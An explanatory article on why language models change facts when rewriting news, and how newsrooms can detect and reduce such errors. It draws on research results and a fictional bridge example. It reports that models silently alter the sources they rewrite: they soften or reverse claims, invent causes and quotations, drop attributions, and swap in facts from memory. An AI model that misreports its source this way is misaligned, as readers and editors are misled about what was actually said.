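# Keeping AI-rewritten news faithful to its source: why language models change facts, and how to check and prevent it

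## What a faithful rewrite of a news story must preserve

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, now rewrite much of the news before people read it. They shorten articles, draft headlines and recast agency reports in other styles. Some web browsers can summarize the open news page on request. The text the model starts from is the *source*. A *rewrite* is any text the model makes from the source that should keep its facts, and its *faithfulness* is how well it agrees with the source. Researchers call content that the source contradicts or does not support a *hallucination*, whether it is a small slip or an outright invention.

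Small errors are much more common. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 US news articles from Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's browser Comet. On average, the article fully supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something the article neither supported nor contradicted. Every sentence was fully supported in only 42% of Comet's summaries, 25% of Edge's and 12% of Chrome's.

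A short fictional story shows what such slips look like:

> The council voted 7–4 on Tuesday to close Harbour Street bridge for about 18 months. Engineers said corrosion may have weakened two of its nine supports. Repairs are expected to cost £12.4m, up from a 2024 estimate of £9.8m. "We cannot rule out a full replacement," said chief engineer Ana Reis.

Suppose an editor asks a model for a fresh version and gets this (also fictional):

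> Harbour Street bridge is to shut for 18 months after an 8–3 council vote on Tuesday. Engineers said corrosion had weakened two of its nine supports. Repairs are expected to cost £12.4m, a third more than the 2024 estimate because of higher steel prices. "We may need a full replacement," said chief engineer Ana Reis.

It reads well, and a reader without the source would have no reason to stop at any of it. It has six errors.

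| Detail | Source | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | 7–4 | 8–3 |
| Length of closure | about 18 months | 18 months |
| Damage | corrosion "may have weakened" two supports | corrosion "weakened" two supports |
| Rise in cost | £9.8m to £12.4m, or 27% | "a third", which would make £13.1m |
| Cause of the rise | none | higher steel prices |
| Quotation | "We cannot rule out a full replacement" | "We may need a full replacement" |

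### How a model produces the text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it reads the instruction, the source and everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the process. The model generates the vote count, the word "about" and the contents of a quotation in this same way, with no separate step for copying figures or quotations exactly.

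*Temperature* is the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each word. Suppose that after "Corrosion" the model gives "may" a probability of 55%, "has" 30% and "weakened" 15%. At a temperature of 1, the software uses those probabilities unchanged. At any other temperature T above zero, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At 0.5, "may" has a 73% chance and "weakened" 5%. At 2, "may" has a 44% chance and "weakened" 23%. At zero, by convention, the software always picks the most likely word. A low temperature therefore makes the output more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. If the model rates "weakened" highest, a temperature of zero will produce "weakened" every time. Users can't always set the temperature. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) generated summaries at 0.3 with DeepSeek-V3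 and at 0.6 with Qwen3-8B, but OpenAI offered no way to adjust it for GPT-5.

### Faithful and true are different things

Faithfulness concerns the source. *Factuality* is agreement with the world, and a rewrite can have either one without the other.

A rewrite can be faithful to its source and still be false. If the reporter misheard the council's 7–3 vote as 7–4, a rewrite that repeats 7–4 is faithful but wrong. *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) leaves this case out by assuming that news articles are correct. That assumption is reasonable for a test set but not for a newsroom, where comparing a rewrite with its source will never expose the reporter's own mistake.

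Unfaithful additions can be false or true. Qi and colleagues built examples of both by attaching descriptions to names in correct summaries. If a story mentions Belfast, adding "a city in America" is unfaithful and false, while adding "a city of the United Kingdom" is unfaithful but true. Xia and colleagues found a real summary that was unfaithful but true. The source article mistakenly gave the title of a chapter in Anthony Fauci's memoir as the title of the book, and the AI summary contradicted it by using the correct title. The steel prices in the bridge story would also be an unfaithful but true addition if steel had in fact pushed up the bill.

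Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, thought that a true addition should not count as an error if it made the summary better, though they acknowledged that researchers had reached no consensus. Their own results gave this view little support, since more than 90% of the additions their models made were wrong, but those models were tiny by present standards. Xia and colleagues examined 144 unverifiable sentences by hand and found that 19 added accurate context, such as the fact that the Sensex and Nifty stock indices are Indian, and only 8 contained a made-up claim.

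An editor cannot tell from the source alone whether an addition is true. Somebody has to check it by doing more reporting, when the rewrite was supposed to build on reporting already done. Automatic checking helps least here. Qi and colleagues found that language models acting as checkers had most difficulty recognising additions that were true but absent from the source. The safer rule for news is therefore to treat every addition as an error until a person has confirmed it. A correction like the one to Fauci's title should go to an editor as a query, because otherwise the original article stays wrong and the outlet has published two versions that disagree.

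### Contradiction, addition and omission

Maynez and colleagues gave the field its older terms, *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* hallucination. They asked trained annotators to mark the unsupported words in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source, as when a model summarizing an article about the London mayoral race called the candidate Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside the source, as when another model renamed Zac Goldsmith "Nigel". More than 70% of the summaries contained at least one of these errors, though that figure is now of historical interest.

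Intrinsic errors are not quite the same as contradictions, nor extrinsic errors the same as unsupported additions, though writers often treat the terms as synonyms. "Corrosion weakened two of its nine supports" is intrinsic because it uses only words from the source, but the source does not contradict it, since the supports may be weak. Much later work instead sorts errors by their logical relation to the source, using the concept of *entailment*. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The council voted 7–4 to close the bridge" entails "most of the councillors who voted wanted it closed".

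Ding and colleagues define this exactly. Let D be the source, s a sentence of the rewrite and E outside knowledge, and let ⊨ mean "entails".

- The source supports s if D ⊨ s.
- It contradicts s if D ⊨ not-s.
- The sentence is *fabricated* if D entails neither s nor not-s, and D and E together do not entail s either.
- It is *out-dependent* if D alone does not entail s, but D and E together do.

The 8–3 vote and "a third" are contradictions, though the second takes a line of arithmetic to see. The steel prices are a fabrication unless a reliable outside record confirms them, in which case they are out-dependent. "Weakened" and the bare "18 months" are also fabrications, because Ding and colleagues classify any wording stronger or more certain than the source as fabrication. The altered quotation is strictly a fabrication too, because nothing in the source rules out that Reis spoke both sentences,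 though it looks like a contradiction to anyone comparing the two texts.

A *model judge* is a language model prompted to make these decisions. Xia and colleagues' judge worked in two steps. The first prompt had the model break a summary into sentences that made sense alone, replacing each pronoun with a name and keeping every hedge and attribution. The second gave it the article and those sentences and had it label each one supported only if the article backed every fact in the sentence, contradicted if the article conflicted with any of them, and unverifiable if the article left any of them open. A sentence with both faults was labeled contradicted. The judge's labels matched human ones on 94% of 880 sentences. The judge generates its labels token by token, like any other text, so it can make mistakes too.

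A rewrite can mislead by omission even when the source entails every sentence in it. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, describes a case in which ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. Both numbers came from the cited article, but ChatGPT left out the article's explanation that only 29 of the 219 events had enough data for a finding. Climate change had intensified 86% of the events with enough data, but a reader of ChatGPT's sentence would calculate 11%.

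Every summary omits things, and most omissions do no harm. An omission misleads when a reader who later learned the missing detail would take a different view of the story. Leaving the 2024 estimate out of the bridge story is harmless, but shortening "two of its nine supports" to "its supports" would lead readers to picture the whole structure giving way. Xia and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they read neutral articles whose summaries were all more negative. The summaries contained no invented facts, but they had mostly kept the criticism and dropped the context that softened it.

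### What a rewrite may change, and where annotators part ways

A faithful rewrite can paraphrase the source and state what a reader can infer from it. Maynez and colleagues did not count either as hallucination. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a summary that correctly reported three fugitives although the number three appeared nowhere in the article. Likewise, a rewrite of the bridge story may say that eleven councillors voted, but not that the council has eleven members, since others could have been absent or abstained.

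Rounding is fine as long as the rounded figure is consistent with the original. "More than £12m" and "up by more than a quarter" are both acceptable, but "up by a third" is wrong because 27% is closer to a quarter.

A rewrite can present the facts in any order that does not imply a cause or timeline missing from the source. Even then, the new order may change how the story affects a reader. One article in the browser audit began by reporting that crews had brought a fire under control, then described how it started. The summaries put the outbreak first, and their measured level of fear went up.

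A rewritten news story must be neither more nor less certain than its source. If a council has voted to close a bridge, "the council may close the bridge" is a bad account of what happened. The judge prompt that Ding and colleagues wrote would allow this wording, because it lets a summary be less certain than its source, though never more certain. That rule is logically sound, since whatever is so is also possible, but it is too lenient for news.

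People who apply such rules still disagree. Two annotators in the browser audit labelled the same 269 sentences and agreed on 87% of them, a kappa of 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in background knowledge. One of Ding and colleagues' sources says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus wore a green jacket, and a summary turns this into a win at the Masters Tournament. Only a reader who knows that Masters winners receive a green jacket would recognize this as a paraphrase. About 9% of the 2,044 sentences in their collection were "out-dependent", meaning that they relied on outside knowledge in this way. Fewer than 1% involved ambiguous wording. For example, one report said that a jet had ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and a summary took this to mean Syria's airspace, although it could equally have meant Turkey's.

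Naming the middle ground has not removed the problem. FaithBench, a 2025 collection of labelled summaries, has categories for "benign" hallucinations, which a reader would accept or even welcome, and "questionable" ones. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), annotators agreed poorly on both. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) notes that hallucination has no universally accepted definition, and reports that its measured frequency changed after people reviewed disputed labels. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the annotators accepted. Before counting errors, a newsroom has to write its own rule on what background knowledge a rewrite may add, and the rule should be strict. Describing the council as "Labour-run" might be accurate and easy to check, but it would still turn a story about a bridge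 into one about a political party.

### Why news is stricter about who said what

The rules for Ding and colleagues' collection allow a summary to state the content of a clearly sourced quotation as plain fact, a convention taken from the reading of academic papers. By that standard, "Corrosion may have weakened two of the bridge's nine supports" is a faithful sentence. In a newspaper it is a fault, because it leaves out the engineers and presents their assessment as the newspaper's own claim.

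Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, found this to be a characteristic failing of AI tools in journalistic work. They assembled 300 documents on the US legal fight over banning TikTok: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They put five questions, from very broad to very specific, to ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages for its answers. The tools were given 10, 100 or 300 of the documents, except ChatGPT, which could take no more than 100. One author reviewed the 40 answers sentence by sentence.

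Twelve of the answers, or 30%, contained at least one hallucination. The paper reports a rate of 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, though it is inconsistent about which of ChatGPT and Gemini gave ten answers and which gave fifteen. Faulty Gemini answers contained an average of four hallucinations each. The annotator rated half of all the hallucinations moderate and 14% alarming. In one of the alarming ones, ChatGPT described the possible ban as a response in kind to Chinese policy, an idea that does not appear in the document it cited.

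The annotator had started from an existing list of error types, such as wrong numbers and wrong dates, but nearly every error fell under "miscellaneous". The paper therefore proposes two new types for journalism. *Unsupported characterisation* is a confident remark about what a document is, whom it addresses or what a speaker intends, such as a claim that an article was "written for a general audience". In the bridge story it might appear as "in a warning to residents, engineers said". *Attribution loss* is when somebody's opinion becomes a general statement, as when a senator's view at a hearing was turned into an uncontested fact about TikTok. Vague hedges such as "is seen as" did not fix this, because they left out who held the view.

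Forty answers on one topic, with one annotator, are not enough to establish how common these problems are, and Hagar and colleagues call their findings directional. Their tools were also answering questions, which leaves more room for commentary than rewriting does. But the same pattern appears in summaries. Of the 163 faulty sentences that Xia and colleagues sorted by hand, 51 had attribution errors, more than any other type, while 9 had made-up claims. The attribution errors usually came from compression, when a summary combined two people's separate statements and credited both people with both statements. Numbers still need checking, even though Hagar and colleagues saw few problems with them. In early 2025 the BBC published a test of four AI assistants on its own journalism. According to the news-industry site Nieman Lab, 19% of the answers introduced factual errors, including wrong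 numbers and dates.

A rewrite must keep the name of whoever makes a contested claim, because readers judge the claim partly by its source. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* describes a case in which Microsoft's Copilot gave the White House's explanation of its tariffs as fact, although several economists had refuted it. A model can also wrongly attribute a claim to the news organisation that reported it. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, when SVT had only reported the criticism. Such an error is serious for a broadcaster with a duty of impartiality.

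Direct quotations must meet an even stricter standard, because readers take quotation marks to mean the speaker's exact words and, according to the toolkit, quotations carry legal liability. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as speaking of a "stupid trade war", when he actually said "It's a very stupid thing to do." In the BBC's test, 13% of the quotations that assistants took from BBC articles either differed from the original or did not appear in the article. On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published a story with quotations that an AI tool had made up, and withdrew it two days later. "Direct quotations must always reflect what a source actually said," its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, wrote in a note reproduced in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. The site then dismissed the reporter,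 according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. "We may need a full replacement" is close to what Ana Reis meant, so an editor might accept it as a paraphrase without quotation marks, but a direct quotation must use her own seven words.

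## Why models add claims and change details

A model's next-word probabilities depend on both the source and patterns learned in training. The source makes some words much more likely than others, but it rarely rules a word out completely. A detail goes wrong when a learned pattern outweighs the source, or when the model combines the source's facts in a way the source does not. We often can't tell which of these caused a particular error. Experiments can show that a cause is real and roughly how much it matters, but the evidence is much stronger for some causes than for others.

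### Reference summaries that contain extra facts

The oldest explanation is that researchers accidentally taught models to add facts. Much of the early research on one-sentence news summaries used XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles that treats each article's introductory sentence as a summary of the rest. Journalists often put a person's full name and job in that first sentence and only the surname after that, so the "summary" contains facts that the remaining text lacks. When Maynez and colleagues had annotators check these introductory sentences, 76.9% contained something the rest of the article did not support.

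Training on such pairs raises the probability of every word in the reference summary, including words that nothing in the article supports. The model can match those words only by learning to supply facts from elsewhere. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) give an example in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, where the article mentions only "Mr Juncker" but the model's summary has "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". They labelled 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 summaries by BART, a leading model at the time, trained on XSum. About 30% of the items had no support in the article, and roughly half of those were true.

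To find out where the true additions came from, the researchers trained two more identical copies of BART to fill in a blanked-out name, given the article and the rest of the summary. One copy learned from XSum and the other from CNN/DailyMail, another collection of news summaries. The first gave many of the true additions a very high probability and the second gave them a very low one, so BART had picked them up from XSum and not from its earlier, more general training. The names with the largest gap between the two probabilities appeared an average of 2.2 times in the ten most similar XSum articles, compared with 0.8 times in the ten most similar CNN/DailyMail articles.

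Developers can filter out the bad pairs, but this can remove most of the training data. *CaPE* (2021), a paper on reducing hallucination, reports that a filtered version of XSum kept only 50,270 of about 204,000 training pairs, and that this kind of filtering can make summaries less fluent or less informative.

The evidence for this cause is strong, but it comes from models that researchers trained specifically to summarize. Today's chatbots learn from a much wider range of text and can summarize on request. But the problem could easily come back if a newsroom trained a model on its own archive. Reporters drew on everything they knew when they wrote old headlines and introductions, and a model trained on enough of them might learn to call the council in the bridge story "Labour-run" without support from the source.

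### Learned knowledge that overrides the source

A model may also replace a detail in the source with a conflicting fact it has learned. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Harmful Factuality*. They replaced names of people, places and other things in 1,000 Wikipedia texts with false ones, then asked eight models either to summarize the text or to rephrase it while preserving its meaning. They counted an output as a harmful correction if it contained the original name and not the false one. In one of their examples, a student's essay calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period. A summary that calls him Chinese would be correct about Confucius, but it would hide the student's mistake from the teacher.

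They chose the false names in two ways. The first used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words so that words with similar meanings have similar numbers. If v is the embedding of the original name, they computed

v′ = v + αδ,

where δ is random noise and α sets its strength (0.1 by default), and then picked the word in the vocabulary whose embedding was closest in direction to v′. This might turn "Einstein" into "Bohr". The second way was to ask a language model for a plausible substitute of the same type and similar length.

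With the noise method, GPT-4o restored the original name in 5.4% of cases when summarizing and 10.5% when rephrasing. Larger models generally did this more often than smaller ones from the same family. In summaries, GPT-4o-mini's rate was 2.8%, while the Llama model with 8 billion parameters had a rate of 4.8% and the one with 1 billion had a rate of 1.9%. This fits the idea that a model with more stored knowledge has more to override the source with. But size doesn't explain all of the differences, because o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, had the highest rate in summaries (7.7%).

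In GPT-4o's summaries, the rate was 11.8% for names in the first quarter of the text and 1.0% for names in the last quarter. Li and colleagues suggest that models may give more weight to the start of a text, or that Wikipedia puts its important facts there. Their full results suggest that much of the gap arises simply because summaries mostly leave out late names. The last row of this table, calculated from their figures, counts only cases where at least one of the two names appeared.

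| GPT-4o, noise method | Summary, early names | Summary, late names | Rephrasing, early names | Rephrasing, late names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original name restored | 11.8% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 13.7% |
| Neither name appears | 70.9% | 95.3% | 16.7% | 35.7% |
| Restored, as a share of cases where either name appears | 41% | 21% | 22% | 21% |

When GPT-4o rephrased a text and kept a name, the name's position made almost no difference. So when an editor asks for a full-length rewrite, details near the end are not necessarily safer.

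The noise method probably overstates the risk for news. It replaces even a two-word name with a single word from the vocabulary, so some planted errors must have been obvious, and a model might correct them as it would a typo. When the substitutes were plausible, as reporters' mistakes usually are, GPT-4o's rates fell to 2.1% for summaries and 2.3% for rephrasing. Names repeated within a text also accounted for much of the effect. When Li and colleagues excluded them, GPT-4o's rate for early names with plausible substitutes dropped from 4.4% to 1.7%.

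Li and colleagues told the models to "Only use the context and knowledge in the given text" and not their "interior knowledge". This instruction roughly halved GPT-4o's rate in summaries and cut GPT-4.1's rate from 5.9% to below 2.5%.

All of these models are now old, but a newer test suggests that the problem persists. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 940 pairs of documents, each document presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The two documents in a pair were identical except that one made a claim the models had learned to accept and the other made a conflicting claim. A summary passed if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, passed on 99% of the documents with accepted claims and 66.7% of those with conflicting claims. Every model had a gap, from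 4 to 32 percentage points, and it was again wider in larger models (26 points for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, 7 for one with 8 billion). The gap was close to zero on political, historical and other disputed questions, where the models had no firmly learned answer.

Some of these failures matter much more to an editor than others. On documents that made harmful or prejudiced claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed by declining to write a summary, which is obvious to any reader. It reported the opposite of the source in only 1.3% of cases. One version of Tulu 3, an open model, did so in 46.9% of cases, with no sign that it had changed the claim. These documents were far more emphatic than a typical news story. When the team gave seven models 328 real posts containing health misinformation, between 37% and 46% of the summaries were unfaithful, but reversals were nearly absent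 and the usual fault was softening, such as changing "confirmed" to "claims". If a newspaper wants to warn readers about a false claim, a journalist should add the warning. When a model weakens a politician's statement without any notice, readers can't judge the politician by what was actually said.

The prompt result also looks less dependable here. Zahraei and colleagues added an instruction to be faithful and tested it on 15 models. The typical improvement was about 9 points, but five models got worse. One was Gemma 3 12B, which had often reported a claim accurately and put its disclaimer separately, but the instruction banned disclaimers. Asking a model to reason before summarizing did not help. With that prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faithful to only 10.3% of the conflicting documents, often failing because it treated the source as parody or a thought experiment.

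#### News that is newer than the model

News can cause this conflict because it often reports events that happened after a model's training data ended. Suppose an agency report refers only to "the mayor" and the city elected a new one last month. A model that fills in the name from memory will probably name the wrong person.

The closest evidence comes from tests that do not involve rewriting. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) shows that a model can give an outdated answer even when it has learned the newer one and can give it when prompted differently. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a paper on Vietnam's administrative reform, summarizes the size of this effect in four open models. The former holder of a position scored higher than the current one in 4.1–10.3% of cases, and adding one line stating the date corrected 61–81% of those. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*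 (2025), small models were worse at telling real news from falsified news when the events happened after their training data ended.

None of these models had a source that contained the right answer, and having one should make the task easier. There still seems to be no direct test in which current models rewrite stories about events they cannot have learned about. Until there is one, titles, office-holders and running totals such as death tolls deserve extra checking.

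### Habits from preference training and from the genre

After a model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it on sample answers and then on preferences between answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, each training example contains two answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. If the preferred answers tend to depart from their sources in some way, the model can learn to do the same.

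Zahraei and colleagues tested this on open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. In the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, the gap between agreeable and conflicting documents was 4.2 points after training on sample answers and 31.2 after DPO. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, it rose from 5.0 to 11.3. The researchers then trained their own models to find the cause. Removing all the safety examples only reduced the overall gap from 21.8 points to 20.2, although faithfulness on safety topics rose by 7.5 points. Rebuilding the preference pairs so that the faithful summary of a conflicting source was the preferred answer reduced the gap more, from 21.6 points to 10.7.

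That is good evidence that preference training affects what a model does with claims it has learned to reject, but it doesn't show that this training rewards unfaithful writing in general. The model that scored answers for Tulu 3 gave the faithful answer a higher score in most pairs, though less often on safety topics (78.6%) than on disputed questions (97.4%).

There are only hypotheses about what causes more ordinary errors. One is that models imitate the habits of a genre. News stories about rising costs usually give a reason, so after "a third more than the 2024 estimate" the words "because of" are a likely continuation. Once the model has written them, it has to supply a cause, such as higher steel prices, even if the source gives none. Another hypothesis is that the people who compare answers favour writing that sounds complete and confident, especially when they don't check it against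 the source. Both are plausible, but no experiment has isolated either in news rewriting.

The evidence that such habits exist is better than the evidence for where they come from. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021 and then revised after comments from an expert. They gave three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) the same first drafts and comments, with instructions ranging from correcting the grammar to expanding the essay. They then converted every version into embeddings and compared how far, and in which direction, each had moved from its draft.

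The students made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction regardless of which company built them. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40–87% more adjectives than the drafts and 31–56% fewer pronouns. General revisions contained more positive language (up 37–54%) and more negative language (up 24–38%).

An embedding responds to style as well as meaning, so these distances don't measure factual accuracy. The examples are more worrying. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison, and dropped "perhaps". It also added a claim that the tension would last until production costs came down.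 The models had also been given an expert's comments, some of which asked for changes of substance, so some of the shifts may have been requested. But probably no comment asked for the comparison to be reversed.

The paper also describes a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to GPT-4o mini. Those who relied on it heavily were 69% more likely to produce a neutral essay than those without access. The researchers assigned access at random, but each participant decided how much to use the model, so people with weaker opinions may have used it more. The essays were also written from scratch, so the trial is less relevant to rewriting than the editing experiment.

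### Compression

Shortening a story creates another kind of error because it forces facts from separate sentences into one. In the bridge story, one sentence is about corrosion that may have weakened two supports, and the next gives £12.4m as the expected cost of repairs. A model shortening this might write "Repairs to two weakened supports will cost £12.4m". Both numbers are right, but nothing in the source limits the £12.4m to those two supports.

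Bad training data can't be the whole explanation, because models can misuse material from an article more often than the examples they learned from. Maynez and colleagues found such errors in 7.4% of the journalists' introductory sentences, which served as the examples, and in 16.9–19.9% of the models' summaries. One of the four models could copy words straight from the article. It added outside material least often but misused the article's own material most often. A model can copy a word correctly and still attach it to the wrong thing. In an example from Cao and colleagues, a summary placed a power station in Swansea, which was actually where a man in the article came from.

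Compression also caused most of the attribution errors in the browser summaries. Nobody seems to have tested how much it matters by having one model rewrite the same stories at several lengths and counting the misattached facts. Such errors don't require compression, because they also occur in translations and full-length paraphrases.

Whether a summary keeps a detail depends partly on where the detail appears in the source. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* reports that summaries resembled the beginning of a text slightly more than its middle or end. The difference was small, and favoring the beginning makes some sense for news, since reporters put the most important facts first. But they often put qualifications, such as the other side's reply or the limits of a study, last.

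### How errors build up over repeated rewrites

A story may go through several models before anyone reads it. An agency report becomes a web article, the article becomes a newsletter item, and a chatbot summarizes the newsletter. Each model can compare its text only with the version it receives, so it cannot detect earlier errors. This gradual movement of facts away from the source is called *factual drift*.

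Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, produced an extreme case by having models translate short texts into another language and back up to 100 times. Their material included 150 BBC articles from 2024, which they chose because the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. One began with a fine for a lorry driver whose load of slabs had fallen off on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. Llama 3.1 8B translated it into Thai and back, with these results:

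| Round | What the story reported |
|---|---|
| 2 | One stone slab fell and damaged a car worth "up to £50,000" |
| 10 | A bus received a $50,000 fine after a large rock fell from it |
| 50 | A bus received $50,000 in compensation after a rock struck it and caused an explosion |
| 100 | A small car received the compensation |

The early changes are easy to miss. By round 2 the slabs had become one slab, and the car was damaged instead of written off. By round 10 the figure for the car's value had become the size of the fine, in a different currency. The models had probably never seen the story, so learned knowledge of the event is unlikely to explain the changes. Shortening is also an unlikely cause, since the text was not getting much shorter.

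The choice of language made a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each version by the share of its claims that the original supported. On average, this score fell more than four times as steeply through Thai as through French with Llama, and more than five times as steeply with Mistral 7B. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models had seen less Thai in training. When chains mixed two models and passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German in each round, the score fell to about 5% by round 10.

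These were small models, and no newsroom translates a story 100 times. But the models also changed facts when asked to rephrase 30 of the BBC articles repeatedly in English while preserving the full meaning. The losses in accuracy had not clearly levelled off by the hundredth round.

A simple calculation shows why even a reliable model can't be trusted over several rounds. Suppose that a story contains 30 facts and each has a 99% chance of surviving a rewrite, independently of the others. The chance that all n facts survive k rewrites is then

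0.99^(n × k).

If each fact independently has a 99% chance of surviving a rewrite, a story with 30 facts has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of getting through one rewrite without an error, and a 22% chance (0.99¹⁵⁰) of getting through five in a row. After the fifth rewrite, a story would have about one and a half wrong facts on average, but most stories would contain at least one.

The 99% chance that each fact survives a rewrite is an assumption, and so is the independence of errors. Independence is doubtful, partly because errors within a rewrite tend to come in groups. If a rewrite turns a lorry into a bus, every statement about the lorry becomes wrong. For the same average number of errors, more stories stay completely intact when the errors are grouped. If all 30 facts always survived or failed together, 99% of stories would survive one rewrite intact and 95% would survive five.

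Successive rewrites also depend on each other. Some wordings are stable, so a model that has reproduced one correctly is likely to do so again. With the temperature close to zero, Llama lost a few facts in its first two rounds of translation through French and then almost none. If every loss happened in the first rewrite, the chance of an intact story would stay at 74% however many rewrites followed. An error can also lead to more errors, because the next model may alter the text to make it coherent. For example, one version had a rock falling from a bus, which is odd, and in later versions the rock hits the bus. The calculation is therefore useful as a warning, but not as a forecast for any particular newsroom.

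#### When generated articles become sources

A model often has several sources that disagree, and some of them may be earlier rewrites. *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) simulated this with four recent models and 12 facts, each paired with a false alternative. In every round, a model wrote a short article from a packet of material in which the false version was more common than the true one. From the third round on, Liu split the process into two branches, one where the packet included the two articles from the previous round and one where it contained outside material of the same length instead.

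By the fifth round, 92 of 96 articles in the branch with reuse contained the complete false claim, compared with 85 of 96 in the other branch. But fewer of them endorsed it, 14 compared with 22. For example, one NASA briefing took place in Washington. After reuse, all eight articles about its location mentioned Houston as a possibility without rejecting it, but none said the briefing took place there.

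The effect of reuse was small and uneven. Liu supplied false material throughout, so 89% of the articles contained the false claim even without reuse, and deleting the false detail from earlier articles made hardly any difference to the next ones. With reuse, seven more articles contained the claim, six of them from a single model, Kimi K2.6. The more useful finding for editors is that attribution doesn't stop an error from spreading. "Some reports place the briefing in Houston" may report the source faithfully, but it still passes the wrong city on to the next writer.

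#### Why each version should start from the original

Suppose an outlet needs five versions of the bridge story, each containing all 30 facts. If it makes each version from the previous one, the fifth has a 22% chance of being free of errors under the assumptions above. If it makes all five from the reporter's text, each has a 74% chance. Working from the original keeps errors from spreading between versions, so on average 1.3 of the five would contain an error, compared with 2.8 in the chain. The outlet still needs to check them, because the chance that all five are right is 22% either way.

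An editor can easily create a chain of rewrites without meaning to. If they ask a chatbot for a rewrite, then a shorter version, then a livelier one, the third version may be based mainly on the second, even though the original is still in the conversation. It is safer to paste the source into a new request and ask for all the changes at once. If that source is itself another outlet's rewrite of an agency report, the model should get the agency report instead.

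## Prompts, decoding methods and training that keep a rewrite close to its source

A newsroom's options for reducing these errors depend on how much of the model it controls. Anyone with a chatbot can change the prompt. Changing how the software picks each word requires the model's word probabilities, which usually means running an open model. Training requires the same access, plus data, money and expertise.

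### Prompts and quotations

The simplest instruction, to use only the source, roughly halved GPT-4o's unwanted corrections in summaries, but similar wording made some other models worse. A more specific prompt lists the details that the model must get right. *NewsLensAI* (Maheshwari, Taploo and Khudabukhsh, 2026) tested this on 1,500 news articles, using software to pick out the people, organisations, places and dates in each article and listing them in the prompt as "Important Entities". In Llama 3's summaries, the overlap with the article's names and dates rose from 93.1% to 98.7%, and the number of invented ones fell by about 60%. BERTScore, which uses embeddings to compare the meaning of two texts, rose from 0.80 to 0.88.

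The gains in this three-page student abstract are less impressive than they look. Maheshwari and colleagues gave the model a list of names and measured how well it reproduced names. No human readers checked the summaries. Gemini 1.5 was tested only with the list, never without it, so we can't tell whether the list helped that model. BERTScore is a weak test of accuracy, because phrases as similar as "corrosion weakened" and "corrosion may have weakened" would probably score almost the same.

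The list also leaves out most numbers. For the bridge story, it would include Harbour Street, Ana Reis and 2024, but not the 7–4 vote or the £12.4m. It could have prevented at most one of the six errors in the fictional rewrite, the missing "about", and only if the software counted "about 18 months" as a date.

A list of whole facts should work better, though even a perfect list doesn't guarantee a faithful rewrite. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025) gave models a set of short claims and asked for a text that included all of them and nothing else. GPT-4o did best of the existing models, but only 27.9% of its texts met both conditions. The paper describes the rest as hallucinated, which is too harsh because a text also failed if it left out a claim. When GPT-4o summarized claims from BBC articles and was allowed to leave some out, 84%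 of its summaries had no unsupported claims. Current models probably do better on both tasks.

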